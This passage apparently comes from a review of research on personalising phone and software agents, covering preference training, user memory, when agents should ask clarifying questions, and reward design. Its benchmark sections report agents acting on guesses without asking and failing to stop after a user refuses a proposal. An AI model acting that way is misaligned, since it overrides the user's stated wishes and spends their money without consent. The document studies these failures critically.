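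The recordings add to the problem because Wu and colleagues encouraged the nine people to choose methods that highlighted their preferences, which probably made their behaviour more distinctive than usual.

This does limited harm when the alignment rate is only a test score, because the success rate is reported alongside it and still credits an agent for using the search bar. Using the alignment rate as a training reward would be worse, because it would teach the agent to avoid good actions that the user happened not to take that day, just as training it to match an annotator does.

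Having each user do the same task several times would give a better personal standard. If someone picks the favourites list nine times out of ten, the agent should probably do the same. If they split evenly between two routes, either should be scored as correct.

FingerTip, the collection of everyday phone use by 95 people, is less strict about this. Yang and colleagues check by hand whether the phone ends in the state the user asked for, and fail any run that takes more than 2.5 times as many steps as the user took. They separately measure how closely the agent's actions resemble the user's, without requiring a match at every step. An agent can therefore succeed by a different route and lose credit only on the similarity measure.

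### TIPO trains on pairs of routes

Some preferences concern how a task is done rather than its outcome. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who differ in how much privacy they will give up for convenience. To order the same dinner, a privacy-minded user might refuse the app's request for their location, type the address, and clear the search history afterwards, while a convenience-minded user would allow the location and order.

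Eight annotators acted out a privacy-minded user and a convenience-minded user on 151 tasks, producing 302 runs. The agent's input includes the type of user. For a privacy-minded user, the careful route is preferred and the quick route is rejected, and the reverse is true for a convenience-minded user.

The natural way to learn from such pairs is DPO, the method that Agentic-DPO applies to an expert's actions. Lin and colleagues apply it step by step. At step $t$, with context $x_t$, preferred action $y_t^+$ and rejected action $y_t^-$, they compute

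$$z_t = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^+\mid x_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t^-\mid x_t)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^+\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^-\mid x_t)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model and $\beta$ is a setting. If $z_t$ is positive, the agent favours the preferred action more strongly than the frozen copy does. The loss, $\log(1+e^{-z_t})$, falls as $z_t$ rises.

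Comparing two routes step by step requires them to have the same number of steps, which they rarely have. If the careful route has five steps and the quick one has three, Lin and colleagues fill the gaps in the quick route with a placeholder called "no_action". When the quick route is preferred, ordinary training then rewards the agent for producing placeholders, which teaches it about the data's format but nothing about the user.

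Standard DPO can avoid padding by summing the log-probabilities over each whole route. But a long route may contain only one or two privacy decisions, and a single score for the whole route doesn't distinguish them from the scrolling and typing.

TIPO, short for trajectory induced preference optimisation, keeps the comparison by step and changes the loss to

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m_t\alpha_t z_t}\right).$$

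The gate $m_t$ is 0 when the preferred action is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. The weight $\alpha_t$ ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how far apart the two actions are on a scale of privacy-related behaviour. The scale comes from written rules, with some help from a language model. At the start of training, $z_t$ is zero and the strength of each update is proportional to $\alpha_t$. Refusing the location request, with a weight of 1, would therefore produce an update ten times as strong as a step with a weight of 0.1. If both routes tap the same restaurant, the weight is 0 and the agent learns nothing from that pair.

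The gate is one-sided so that it keeps pairs in which only the careful route takes an extra step. If the careful route clears the search history and the quick route has a placeholder there, the pair still counts, because the privacy-minded user wants that step.

Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same data:

| Training | Step success | Compliance | Distinction |
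|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.17% | 36.86 | 59.26% |
| SFT, then DPO | 65.34% | 31.94 | 59.26% |
| SFT, then TIPO | 65.60% | 46.22 | 66.67% |

Step success measures how closely the agent's route matches the meaning of the reference route for that type of user, not the share of tasks completed. Compliance measures how fully the agent reproduces the protective actions for one type of user and the convenient actions for the other. Distinction is the share of tasks on which the agent takes suitably different routes when only the type of user changes.

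The compliance result is the most convincing. Compliance was lower with DPO than with SFT alone, which fits the diagnosis that ordinary preference training handles these pairs badly. TIPO scored 38.93 without the gate and 35.52 without the weights, so both parts seem to help. The distinction scores are much weaker evidence. They are consistent with a test set of 27 tasks, on which TIPO would have succeeded on 18, two of the other methods on 17, and DPO on 16.

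TIPO was weakest on shopping, payments and bookings. The agent acting for a privacy-minded user scored only 23.33 on these tasks, compared with 96.89 on account and file tasks, where a higher score means more protective behaviour. Lin and colleagues explain that the two types of user mostly follow the same steps when making purchases and differ in subtler ways, such as whether they reuse stored details.

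TIPO trains an agent to act on a preference that someone has already put into the input, so it also doesn't infer anything about the user. Another component would have to infer the preference, for example from the user's refusal of the last six location requests.

### HIM-Agent remembers months of use

HIM-Agent, the memory that Lyu and colleagues designed for PersonalAlign, finds such patterns in two months of a user's phone records. It groups similar records and updates the groups each day. Two records are similar if their instructions have similar meanings, share words, and led to similar sequences of actions. The most typical instruction and run then represent each group.

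When a user makes a vague request, the agent receives the typical instruction and actions from a matching group of the user's past requests. For "order dinner for Friday", it might see that the user usually opens a particular delivery app and goes to the favourites list. Grouping helps prevent a one-off choice from counting as much as a habit.

Lyu and colleagues used the first 80% of each person's records as history and drew test requests from the rest. Annotators removed details that the history could supply. They then scored agents against the user's own actions on recorded screens, giving more weight to early steps because opening the wrong app spoils everything after it. On this weighted score the agent Qwen3-VL did as follows:

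| Request and help given | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete request | 52.9 |
| Vague request, no history | 26.6 |
| Vague request, most recent records | 33.2 |
| Vague request, profile written by a language model | 35.2 |
| Vague request, most similar records | 35.4 |
| Vague request, HIM-Agent | 42.3 |

Leaving out the preference halved the score, and HIM-Agent recovered about 60% of the loss. Looking up similar records was enough for more than half of that recovery. Comparing action sequences as well as instructions made a real difference, since the score fell to 37.3 when only instructions were compared.

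The test favours memory because annotators chose requests whose missing details were in the history. It can't measure how often HIM-Agent would apply an old preference to an unrelated request.

HIM-Agent also looks for routines, which are groups that recur at the same time and in the same kind of place, and offers help before the user asks. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 100 situations in which no help was needed. GPT-5.1 made a suggestion in 49 of them with HIM-Agent's memory, compared with 62 when it had only the most recent records. Users can easily dismiss an unwanted suggestion, but an agent that acted on its guesses would place many unwanted orders.

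Yang and colleagues also found prediction hard on FingerTip, where people guessed the user's intended task correctly 30.3% of the time and the best model 12.8%. For tasks the user has requested, they use memory more simply than HIM-Agent does. They give the agent the user's complete action sequence from one similar past task and let it imitate the style.

### Me-Agent writes notes to itself

*Me-Agent* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores preferences as ordinary text. The agent tries each practice task more than once, a vision-language model scores the attempts, and a language model compares them and writes down lessons. General lessons go into every prompt. A second memory holds notes about each app, such as where the buttons are and what the user likes to play, which the agent retrieves only when it needs that app.

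Wang and colleagues tested Me-Agent on requests from 60 FingerTip users with the name of the app removed. Me-Agent chose the right app every time, while two agents without a preference memory chose it 60% and 40% of the time. But the "right" app is defined as the one the user opens most often for that kind of task, so a simple tally would also score 100%.

Requests like "play my favorite song" are harder because the agent has to find both the app and the song. Me-Agent completed 50% of these, compared with 30% and 12.5% for the other two.

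In one example from Me-Agent's instructions, a user prefers QQ Music 75% of the time, so the agent should use it by default. If the user keeps the same habits, that default will be wrong for one request in four. The user may want the other app in the car or for a partner's playlists, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Me-Agent doesn't consider the user's current situation.

### Weights, memory or a rewritten request

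These systems store user preferences in different places, and what the model learns in training is often separate from the information the system has about a particular user.

| System | What training changes | Where this user's preference is |
|---|---|---|
| SmartAgent | How to navigate and judge items | In a sentence written during the current task |
| TIPO | How to act for each type of user | In a label supplied with the task |
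| IFRAgent | How to rewrite requests | In a list of habits, then in the rewritten request |
| HIM-Agent | Nothing | In grouped records of past use |
| Me-Agent | Nothing | In written notes |

None of them stores one person's tastes in the model's weights. Doing so would let a preference affect many small actions without any lookup, but it would mean training and storing separate weights for each user. Mistakes, such as wrongly learning that a user loves chilli, would also be hard to find and remove because there would be no written entry to delete.

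TIPO is a sensible compromise for preferences that many people share. The model learns during training what a privacy-minded person does at a permission request, and then it only needs the right label for each user. It wouldn't work for individual tastes, such as a favourite curry, because no developer can collect paired routes for every dish.

Memory suits those individual details because it can be updated quickly when the user moves house or gives up meat, and the user can delete it. But the system has to keep a long record of what someone does on their phone, which a privacy-minded user might not allow.

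A rewritten request is the easiest to check. If IFRAgent turns "order dinner for Friday" into "order a spicy dish for Friday from a nearby restaurant", the user could read the new version and object before the agent spends any money. Lyu and colleagues argue against rewriting because it personalises only the instruction, while their agent's memory can influence each action. For example, a rewritten request may not mention location sharing if nobody knew the app would ask. IFRAgent partly answers this objection by rewriting the procedure as well as the request. Lyu and colleagues don't compare the two approaches in an experiment.

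Each system has its own test and baselines, so we can't use the scores to rank them. For most phone agents, the best starting point is probably an editable memory that supplies details for a request the user can read, with training reserved for skills that every user needs. HIM-Agent's results suggest trying a plain search of past records first, since it needs few resources and provides a good part of the benefit.

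All the systems that rely on history share a weakness that Lyu and colleagues call the cold-start problem. When a user is new, or orders food for a guest with an allergy for the first time, the agent has no relevant history and has to guess or ask.

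## When should an agent ask the user, and how is asking trained?

An agent should ask the user a question when the expected harm from a wrong guess, such as wasted money or a spoiled meal, outweighs the little time the user would spend answering.

### The ask-or-act calculation

Suppose a wrong dinner order costs the user 10 units of money and annoyance, and a question costs 1. If the agent is 60% sure that the user wants the green curry, ordering it has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected cost is 0.5, so it should place the order. In general, an agent with confidence $p$ should ask when

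$$(1-p)\,C > c,$$

where $C$ is the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ is the cost of the question. With these numbers, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%.

How much a wrong guess matters depends on the decision. If the search bar and the favourites list lead to the same dinner, a wrong guess does no harm and the agent has no reason to ask. If the user can cancel the order for free, $C$ is small and the agent can guess more often.

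The rule assumes that the user's answer removes all of the agent's uncertainty. A question that only raised the agent's confidence from 85% to 90% would reduce the expected loss from 1.5 to 1, and that reduction of 0.5 is smaller than the loss from asking.

Small doubts can also add up. If the agent is 95% sure of each of the dish, the time and the address, it has about an 86% chance of getting all three right, and the expected cost of ordering is about 1.4. Asking about only one of them would save less than half a unit, but repeating the whole order in one message and asking for a "yes" costs 1 and removes nearly all the risk.

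This depends on the agent's confidence matching its accuracy. An agent that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time will order without asking, even though the true expected cost of doing so is 3.

### Why copying recordings teaches no questions

An annotator told to order the green curry from a named restaurant at seven has nothing to ask, so the recording contains only taps and typing. An agent that copies it learns to almost never ask questions. Recordings of vague requests can be worse, because if the annotator picks a dish they like, the agent learns to choose without finding out what the user wants.

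In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence of this. Their agents make breakfast in a text-based simulated home for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The team trained Llama 3.1 70B to follow a teacher, a copy of the same model that could see the preferences and so never needed to ask. The trained student asked about one question per task and satisfied 16.5% of new users' preferences. The untrained model asked 2.3 questions and satisfied 34.3%, and even a version that never asked satisfied 28.6%.

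The student probably did so badly because it learned to act as if it had information that only the teacher had. The training method, DPO, may also have discouraged questions directly. Whenever the student's action differed from the teacher's, it was used as the rejected example, so any question the teacher didn't ask would have been rejected too.

Training on human ratings can have a similar effect. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding a model for highly rated single replies discourages it from asking questions, because a question helps only later in the conversation.

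### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping someone whose goal the helper doesn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a version with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human.

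If asking a question reduces the shared reward by 1 and the answer would prevent an expected loss of 4, a robot that maximises that reward will ask without a separate bonus for asking. The human also has a reason to teach, since a better-informed robot increases the reward they share.

Someone who knows that an agent is learning from them may behave differently from usual in order to teach it, which makes their history harder to interpret as a record of their habits. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A human who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 would make two paperclips if working alone. A robot that initially considered every strength of preference equally likely would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead,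 the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on their own two items and gains 3.2 from the robot's.

Assistance games are hard to solve when there are many possible goals, and earlier experiments used about ten or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The human knows which house to build, and the assistant has to work it out while helping. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

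A standard RL method learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts rewards and the human's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It also reduced the number of actions real players needed.

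The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it learns by watching the player and from the player's corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This works well in Minecraft because a misplaced block is easy to remove, but an agent that is about to pay for dinner needs to find out what the user wants first.

### How often agents ask

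*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models ask enough questions when planning a trip. The agent starts with a vague request and can message a simulated user, search for options or make a recommendation. The user reveals a preference only when the agent asks about the right topic or has gone several turns without progress, and even then only hints at it. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule.

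Claude 4 Sonnet did best at asking, but uncovered only 26.3% of the user's preferences that way. The simulated user volunteered another 7.9%. Averaged across models, about 20% of answers met all of the user's wishes.

GPT-4o made the most correct recommendations, choosing a suitable flight, hotel or other item 36.1% of the time. That isn't far above the success rate of about a quarter expected from picking at random among the options that fit the trip. When models could recommend several options for each item, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 even though it uncovered fewer preferences, probably because its recommendations covered more possibilities.

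Qian and colleagues found that the models often guessed early and rarely asked too many questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 21 models that had to tailor explanations to a user. The models could use five turns but asked 1.42 questions on average. In 29.0% of cases, their personalised answer suited the user worse than a generic one.

Newer models operate software much better but still ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 130 iPhone tasks. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events from one fictional user and can question a simulated version of that user. It can infer some missing details from the log, but only the user can supply the rest. If the user asks for a table tomorrow at "my usual restaurant", the agent can work out which restaurant from the log but has to ask how many people are coming.

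Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of the tasks. It got 76.3% of the details it could infer right, but only 51.3% of those it had to ask the user about. It asked for only 44.2% of the details that required asking, and the other models asked for 10.6% to 25.7%.

Some agents never noticed that there was a decision to make, such as one that booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in. Others noticed but guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then decided not to. Giving that model the full log instead of no history helped it infer preferences, but the share of necessary questions it asked fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. A long history may make an agent more confident about things the history doesn't contain.

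### Putting questions into the training data

If recordings contain no questions, a developer can add them. Patel and colleagues do this with a method called Reflection-DPO:

1. The student attempts a task. At each step, the teacher, which knows the user's preferences, gives the action it would take.
2. If the two disagree, the student sees both actions and writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the question might be about toppings.
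3. The method measures how much the question raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. If the increase is large enough, the question becomes the preferred example for DPO.
4. Otherwise, the teacher's action becomes the preferred example, unless the student finds it too unlikely, in which case the method discards the step. The student's original action is the rejected example.

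The third step matters because the student tends to write a question even when it isn't missing any information.

These are the results for users whose preferences played no part in training:

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, which knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

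Reflection-DPO clearly teaches the agent to ask, but the agent asks many questions for a small gain. About 5.5 preferences apply to each task, so the gain of 8.6 points amounts to roughly half a preference, for seven extra questions. Some useful answers probably didn't help because the agent then failed to carry out the step, as even the teacher often did. The method also doesn't penalize questions, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the agent asks more than it needs to.

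*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) compares whole conversations instead of single steps. Its agent handles written requests, such as a request for a book recommendation, and doesn't operate any software. GPT-4 writes an ideal reply based on a description of the user. The agent, which can't see the description, holds ten practice conversations with a simulated user. Each conversation is scored by how probable an untrained model finds the ideal reply after it. SFT trains the agent on the highest-scoring conversation, and DPO then trains it to prefer that conversation to the lowest-scoring one. A separate part of the loss trains the final reply, because an agent can ask good questions and still make poor use of the answers.

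GPT-4 preferred the trained agent's replies to the untrained agent's 83.2% of the time. The figure was 73.8% for an earlier method, STaR-GATE, which learns only from the best conversations, and 61.3% for DPO without SFT. Contrasting good conversations with bad ones therefore seems to help, provided the agent is first trained on good ones. However, GPT-4 both wrote the ideal replies and judged the results, so the scores may partly reflect its own preferences. Because the ideal reply is a single reference, a conversation that led to an equally good book GPT-4 hadn't chosen could also count as bad.

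### Rewarding a whole conversation

With a simulated user, a developer can also train an agent through RL, so that it discovers useful questions for itself. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight environments for this:

| Environment | The agent's task |
|---|---|
| TravelGym | Find out travel preferences and recommend bookings |
| IntentionGym | Clarify a vague request |
| TauGym | Serve a customer using tools |
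| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of |
| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a story |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden rule for a set of numbers |
| PersuadeGym | Change the user's mind |
| SearchGym | Answer questions using web search |

They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on five of these and kept IntentionGym, TelepathyGym and SearchGym for testing.

The difficulty is how to reward a question that helps only later. Suppose the agent asks two questions and then recommends the right dinner, and only the recommendation earns a point. The turn rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Qian and colleagues considered four ways of using them:

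- **Naive:** keep 0, 0 and 1. The questions earn nothing, and training quickly collapsed.
- **Equalised:** give every turn the same reward.
- **Reward-to-go:** credit each turn with the rewards that follow, discounted for delay. With a discount factor of 0.8, for example, the turns earn 0.64, 0.8 and 1.
- **Exponential:** rescale the rewards to lie between 0.5 and 1, so the turns earn 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

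GRPO also needs one score for the whole conversation, so that it can compare attempts. One option is to add up the turn rewards. The other is to discount later ones:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-1} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, $T$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the dinner conversation scores 0.64, and one that needed four questions would score 0.41. The plain sum is 1 for both. Discounting therefore puts a small price on every extra question.

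These are the average scores over all eight environments:

| Turn rewards | Conversation score | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equalised | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

Changing only the conversation score made a difference of about 0.06, compared with at most 0.04 for changing only the turn rewards. Qian and colleagues conclude that how a developer scores the whole conversation matters more than how finely they divide the reward among turns. The gap is modest, but conveniently, the simplest turn scheme worked best. The other schemes don't separate good questions from useless ones. The exponential scheme, for example, gives both 0.5 if neither earns an immediate reward.

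The models needed SFT before RL. Those that skipped it levelled off early at lower scores, while those that had first copied GPT-4o's conversations kept improving. RL can't reinforce useful questions if the agent never asks any. TIER's outcome-only agent had the same problem with long tasks, and the need for SFT also fits the TO-GATE result.

TravelGym reuses UserBench's test trips, and the trained 8B model scored 0.573 there, compared with 0.364 for GPT-4o. There is weaker evidence that the agents learned a general skill of asking. On IntentionGym, which focuses on clarifying requests and wasn't used in training, the 4B model's score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81. On TelepathyGym it solved five more of the 41 tasks. Both tests used a simulated user, who may be more patient than a real one.

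### The burden on the user

A simple instruction can make an agent ask more, but many of its questions may be unnecessary. When Ning and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to identify what it didn't know and ask about it before starting, its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. It requested 85.0% of the details that only the user could supply, up from 25.7%, but the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

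As a rough estimate, using the dinner example's penalties of 10 for a failed task and 1 for each message to the user, the instruction lowers the average penalty per task from about 6.3 to 6.0. If the penalty per message were more than about 1.3, the user would be better off without the instruction.

A simple way to discourage an agent from contacting the user too often is to subtract a penalty for each contact during training. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, maximising $R - wU$, where $R$ is the task reward, $U$ is the number of contacts and $w$ is the penalty per contact. Larger penalties reduced contact but also hurt performance, because the agent explored less. The Pareto frontier in the title is the set of results at which an agent can't do better on the task without contacting the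 user more.

Their method, BAO, penalises specific behaviours instead. The agent first learns from examples in which GPT-4o tracks its hypotheses and plans what to find out next. RL then penalises the agent for contacting the user twice in a row without gathering information in between, and for using up its budget on thinking. On FunctionGym, a 4B model trained with BAO solved 53.5% of tasks within two contacts, compared with 41.0% for UserRL. Contacts made up 21% of its turns instead of 38%.

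However, a "contact" in these experiments means submitting an answer for the user to check. Clarifying questions don't count, even in TelepathyGym, where a simulated user answers them. An agent that asked twelve questions and then submitted one correct answer would be counted as making one contact. BAO is good evidence that agents can learn to stop using people to check their guesses, but it doesn't show how to limit clarifying questions. Other researchers reward low user effort directly, alongside task success.

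A targeted penalty on questions still seems the right idea. A developer could use iPrefBench's labels to penalise only questions that the user's history already answers.

### Acting, seeking consent or staying silent

An agent that offers help before the user requests it can act, ask first or do nothing. Suppose it is Friday evening and the agent is considering ordering the user's usual curry. A wrong order has a penalty of 10, asking has a penalty of 1, and missing an order the user wanted has a penalty of 3. If the agent is 60% sure the user wants the curry, the expected penalty is 4 for ordering, 1 for asking and 1.8 for doing nothing, so it should ask. If it is only 20% sure, doing nothing is the best choice, with an expected penalty of 0.6. With these numbers, the agent should do nothing below about 33% confidence, order without asking above 90%, and ask in between.

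*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice on a working Android emulator. In 64 of the tasks, the agent gets no instruction, only the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past actions. It has to decide whether to act, propose something or stay silent, and if the user refuses a proposal, it has to stop. Another 86 tasks are vague requests, such as ordering lunch, and 42 are fully specified.

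Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of 11 models, succeeding on 60.4% of all tasks. It completed 94.4% of the easy specified tasks but only 44.2% of the vague requests. It was too ready to act on a guess in both kinds of open-ended task, vague requests and tasks with no instruction. On vague requests, 66.7% of its failures came from asking too little. When it had no instruction, 60% of its failures came from stepping in when it shouldn't have, and 20% from staying silent when it should have helped. Telling it to be more cautious might therefore help with both kinds, as long as it still offered help that people wanted.

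Other models handled that trade-off poorly. Qwen3.5-397B stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases where it should have, but acted in only 31.8% of the cases where it should have helped. Asking more questions was not enough either. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many as Claude on the vague requests but completed fewer of those requests.

Qwen3.5-122B was the best model at respecting refusals, but it stopped only 83.3% of the time. Once the user has said no, the agent no longer has to estimate what the user wants. A developer shouldn't rely on training alone to make the agent stop, and can have the software block the payment after a refusal.

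## Does training for task success reduce attention to the user?

An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks might learn to neglect its user. This doesn't imply that an agent trained to suit its user will finish fewer tasks. The neglect might occur only because nothing else was rewarded, in which case adding a reward for suiting the user would reduce task completion only slightly.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) tested both claims with a method called PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalisation). Like UserRL, PPP trains an agent by reinforcement learning with a simulated user.

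### How PPP works

Sun and colleagues start with detailed requests and have a language model make them vague, keeping at most one key detail. Coding requests shrink from an average of 194 words to 11. In one example, a long description of a teenager who went missing several times becomes a question about what colour shirt "they" were wearing, without identifying who "they" are.

In this environment, called UserVille, the agent can then question the simulated user, which has the original request. Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about how the agent should interact. Twelve appear in training, such as wanting short questions, multiple-choice questions or no questions. The other eight appear only in testing and are stranger, such as wanting every question in Italian or a joke in each question.

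The reward has three parts:

- **Productivity** rewards a correct result.
- **Proactivity** adds 0.05 if the user can answer every question from the original request. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would take real work, such as inspecting the code.
- **Personalisation** adds 0.05 if the agent fully follows the user's preference and subtracts a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty ranges from 0.1 for each long-winded question to 1 for asking anything of a user who wants no questions.

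The method adds these up and limits the total to between 0 and 1. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. A success with both bonuses comes to 1.1, which is cut to 1, so the bonuses add nothing to an already flawless run. A failure can earn at most 0.1, however well the agent treated the user. A success that included one question that took real work to answer still earns about 0.5. Completing the task therefore usually matters much more than treating the user well, which is probably one reason the user rewards did so little harm to the task score.

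Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct with GRPO to find the functions in a program that need changing to fix a bug, and to answer difficult research questions by searching documents. They tested the model on 488 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and 100 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus.

### Did users or tasks suffer?

The table shows the results with vague requests, averaged over all 20 preferences. The coding task score is F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly chosen functions. The research score is the percentage of correct answers. Proactivity is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user, and personalisation is the percentage in which the agent followed the preference.

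| Agent | Coding: task | Coding: proactivity | Coding: personalisation | Research: task | Research: proactivity | Research: personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Task reward only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |
| Task and proactivity | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
| Task and personalisation | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
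| All three rewards | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.83 | 36.60 | 12.96 | 22.50 | 43.15 | 71.36 |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent worse at following preferences but hardly changed its proactivity. Personalisation fell by about 12 points on coding and 17 on research, while task scores rose by 18 and 7.

The task-only agent hadn't learned how users wanted to be asked, but it was probably still getting useful information from them. When agents couldn't ask anything, the coding score was 64.50 with precise requests and 44.11 with vague ones. The task-only agent, which could ask questions, scored 56.77 with vague requests.

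There is much less evidence that training agents to suit users reduces task success. Adding both user rewards lowered the coding score by half a point and raised the research score by 1.2 points, or about one question in 100. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Following a user's preference often helps with the task too. A user who wants multiple-choice questions will answer "I don't know" to any other kind, so an agent that ignores the preference doesn't get the information it needs. IFRAgent and TIPO also suited users better without doing worse on the task.

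The user who wants no questions is different, because the agent has to guess when the request is vague. The penalty for a single question is as large as the reward for a correct answer. Serving this user could well reduce task success, but the drop would be hard to see in an average over 20 preferences. If the task score fell by ten points for this user and stayed the same for the other 19, the average would fall by only half a point. A developer should look at task success separately for each preference.

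An average success rate can also hide a loss on one kind of task. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) describes a personalised customer-service agent that tied for the best overall success rate on the tau2 benchmark. Compared with the same agent without personalisation, it succeeded less often on airline tasks (73.3% against 85.0%) and more often on telecom tasks (61.7% against 48.3%). The sample was too small to rule out an overall loss of more than two points.

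### The two user rewards compete

The clearest conflict in PPP is between proactivity and personalisation. On the coding task, removing the proactivity reward raised personalisation from 89.26 to 94.21, and removing the personalisation reward raised proactivity from 75.55 to 87.15. On the research task, neither removal changed the other score much.

Some of this conflict comes from how Sun and colleagues define the rewards. One user wants at least three questions, and each extra question is another chance to ask something the user can't answer. Another user wants no questions, so the agent satisfies the personalisation reward by asking none. But if it then gets a vague task wrong, the session counts as high-effort, because the user has to find and correct the mistake.

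Removing the proactivity reward also lowered the task score, by 2.9 points on coding and 3.6 on research. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to agents asking many poor questions instead of finding out what is blocking them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent trained only for task success had no proactivity reward either and got the best coding score. The drop may come from rewarding personalisation without proactivity, which encourages an agent to ask in the right style whether or not the question is useful.

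In a separate test of the proactivity reward, an agent with neither bonuses nor penalties asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 51% were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. The penalties reduced the number of questions and accounted for most of the rise in the share that were good, while the bonuses kept the agent from asking too few.

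### Manners, not dinner

The preferences in PPP cover how the agent asks questions, not what result the user wants. For "order dinner for Friday", PPP could teach an agent to ask one short question instead of five long ones, but the right dinner would still be the one specified in the original detailed request.

This makes it easier to reconcile the user rewards with the task. An agent can usually ask for a file name in Italian as easily as in English, and the correct function is the same in both languages.

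The personalisation score also counts only sessions in which the agent asked at least one question. If this rule is taken literally, an agent can never score well with the user who wants no questions, because sessions without questions don't count and any question violates the preference. Two agents' scores may also cover different sets of sessions, so some of the fall from 69.07 to 57.43 could come from a change in when the agent asked questions rather than how it asked them.

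However, results for a single preference suggest the decline is real. One of the test-only users wants questions in JSON, a structured data format. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent without the personalisation reward, its score for this user fell from about 1.00 to 0.30. Its average score over the eight test-only preferences rose at first, then fell after about 100 of the 200 training steps.

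Preferences about the result are harder to satisfy. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel bookings in which the user's wishes can change during the conversation. A user might insist on a colour that is out of stock, or not realise that they need checked luggage until a flight that includes it comes up. The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Satisfying the user is most of the task here, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agent should sacrifice task success or attention to the user.

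However, a developer still has to decide how to reward an agent when users want different results. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a day trip to Tokyo that one user wants to spend in museums and another at anime attractions. They argue that an agent trained to please the average user has to compromise between the two.

Their method, PARPO, scores the general quality of a plan separately from how well it suits the user. It converts each score into its own advantage and then combines the two:

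$$A^{\text{total}} = w_{\text{base}}A^{\text{base}} + w_{\text{pers}}A^{\text{pers}}.$$

The weights $w$ are settings. The personal advantage also accounts for the scores this user's plans usually get. If one user's plans usually score about 0.9 and another's about 0.4, a score of 0.6 is low for the first user and high for the second. Comparing both with a shared average would hide this. Zhang and colleagues report better personalisation with no loss of factual or logical quality. Keeping the scores separate lets a developer see a real conflict but doesn't remove it.

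### New tasks and real programmers

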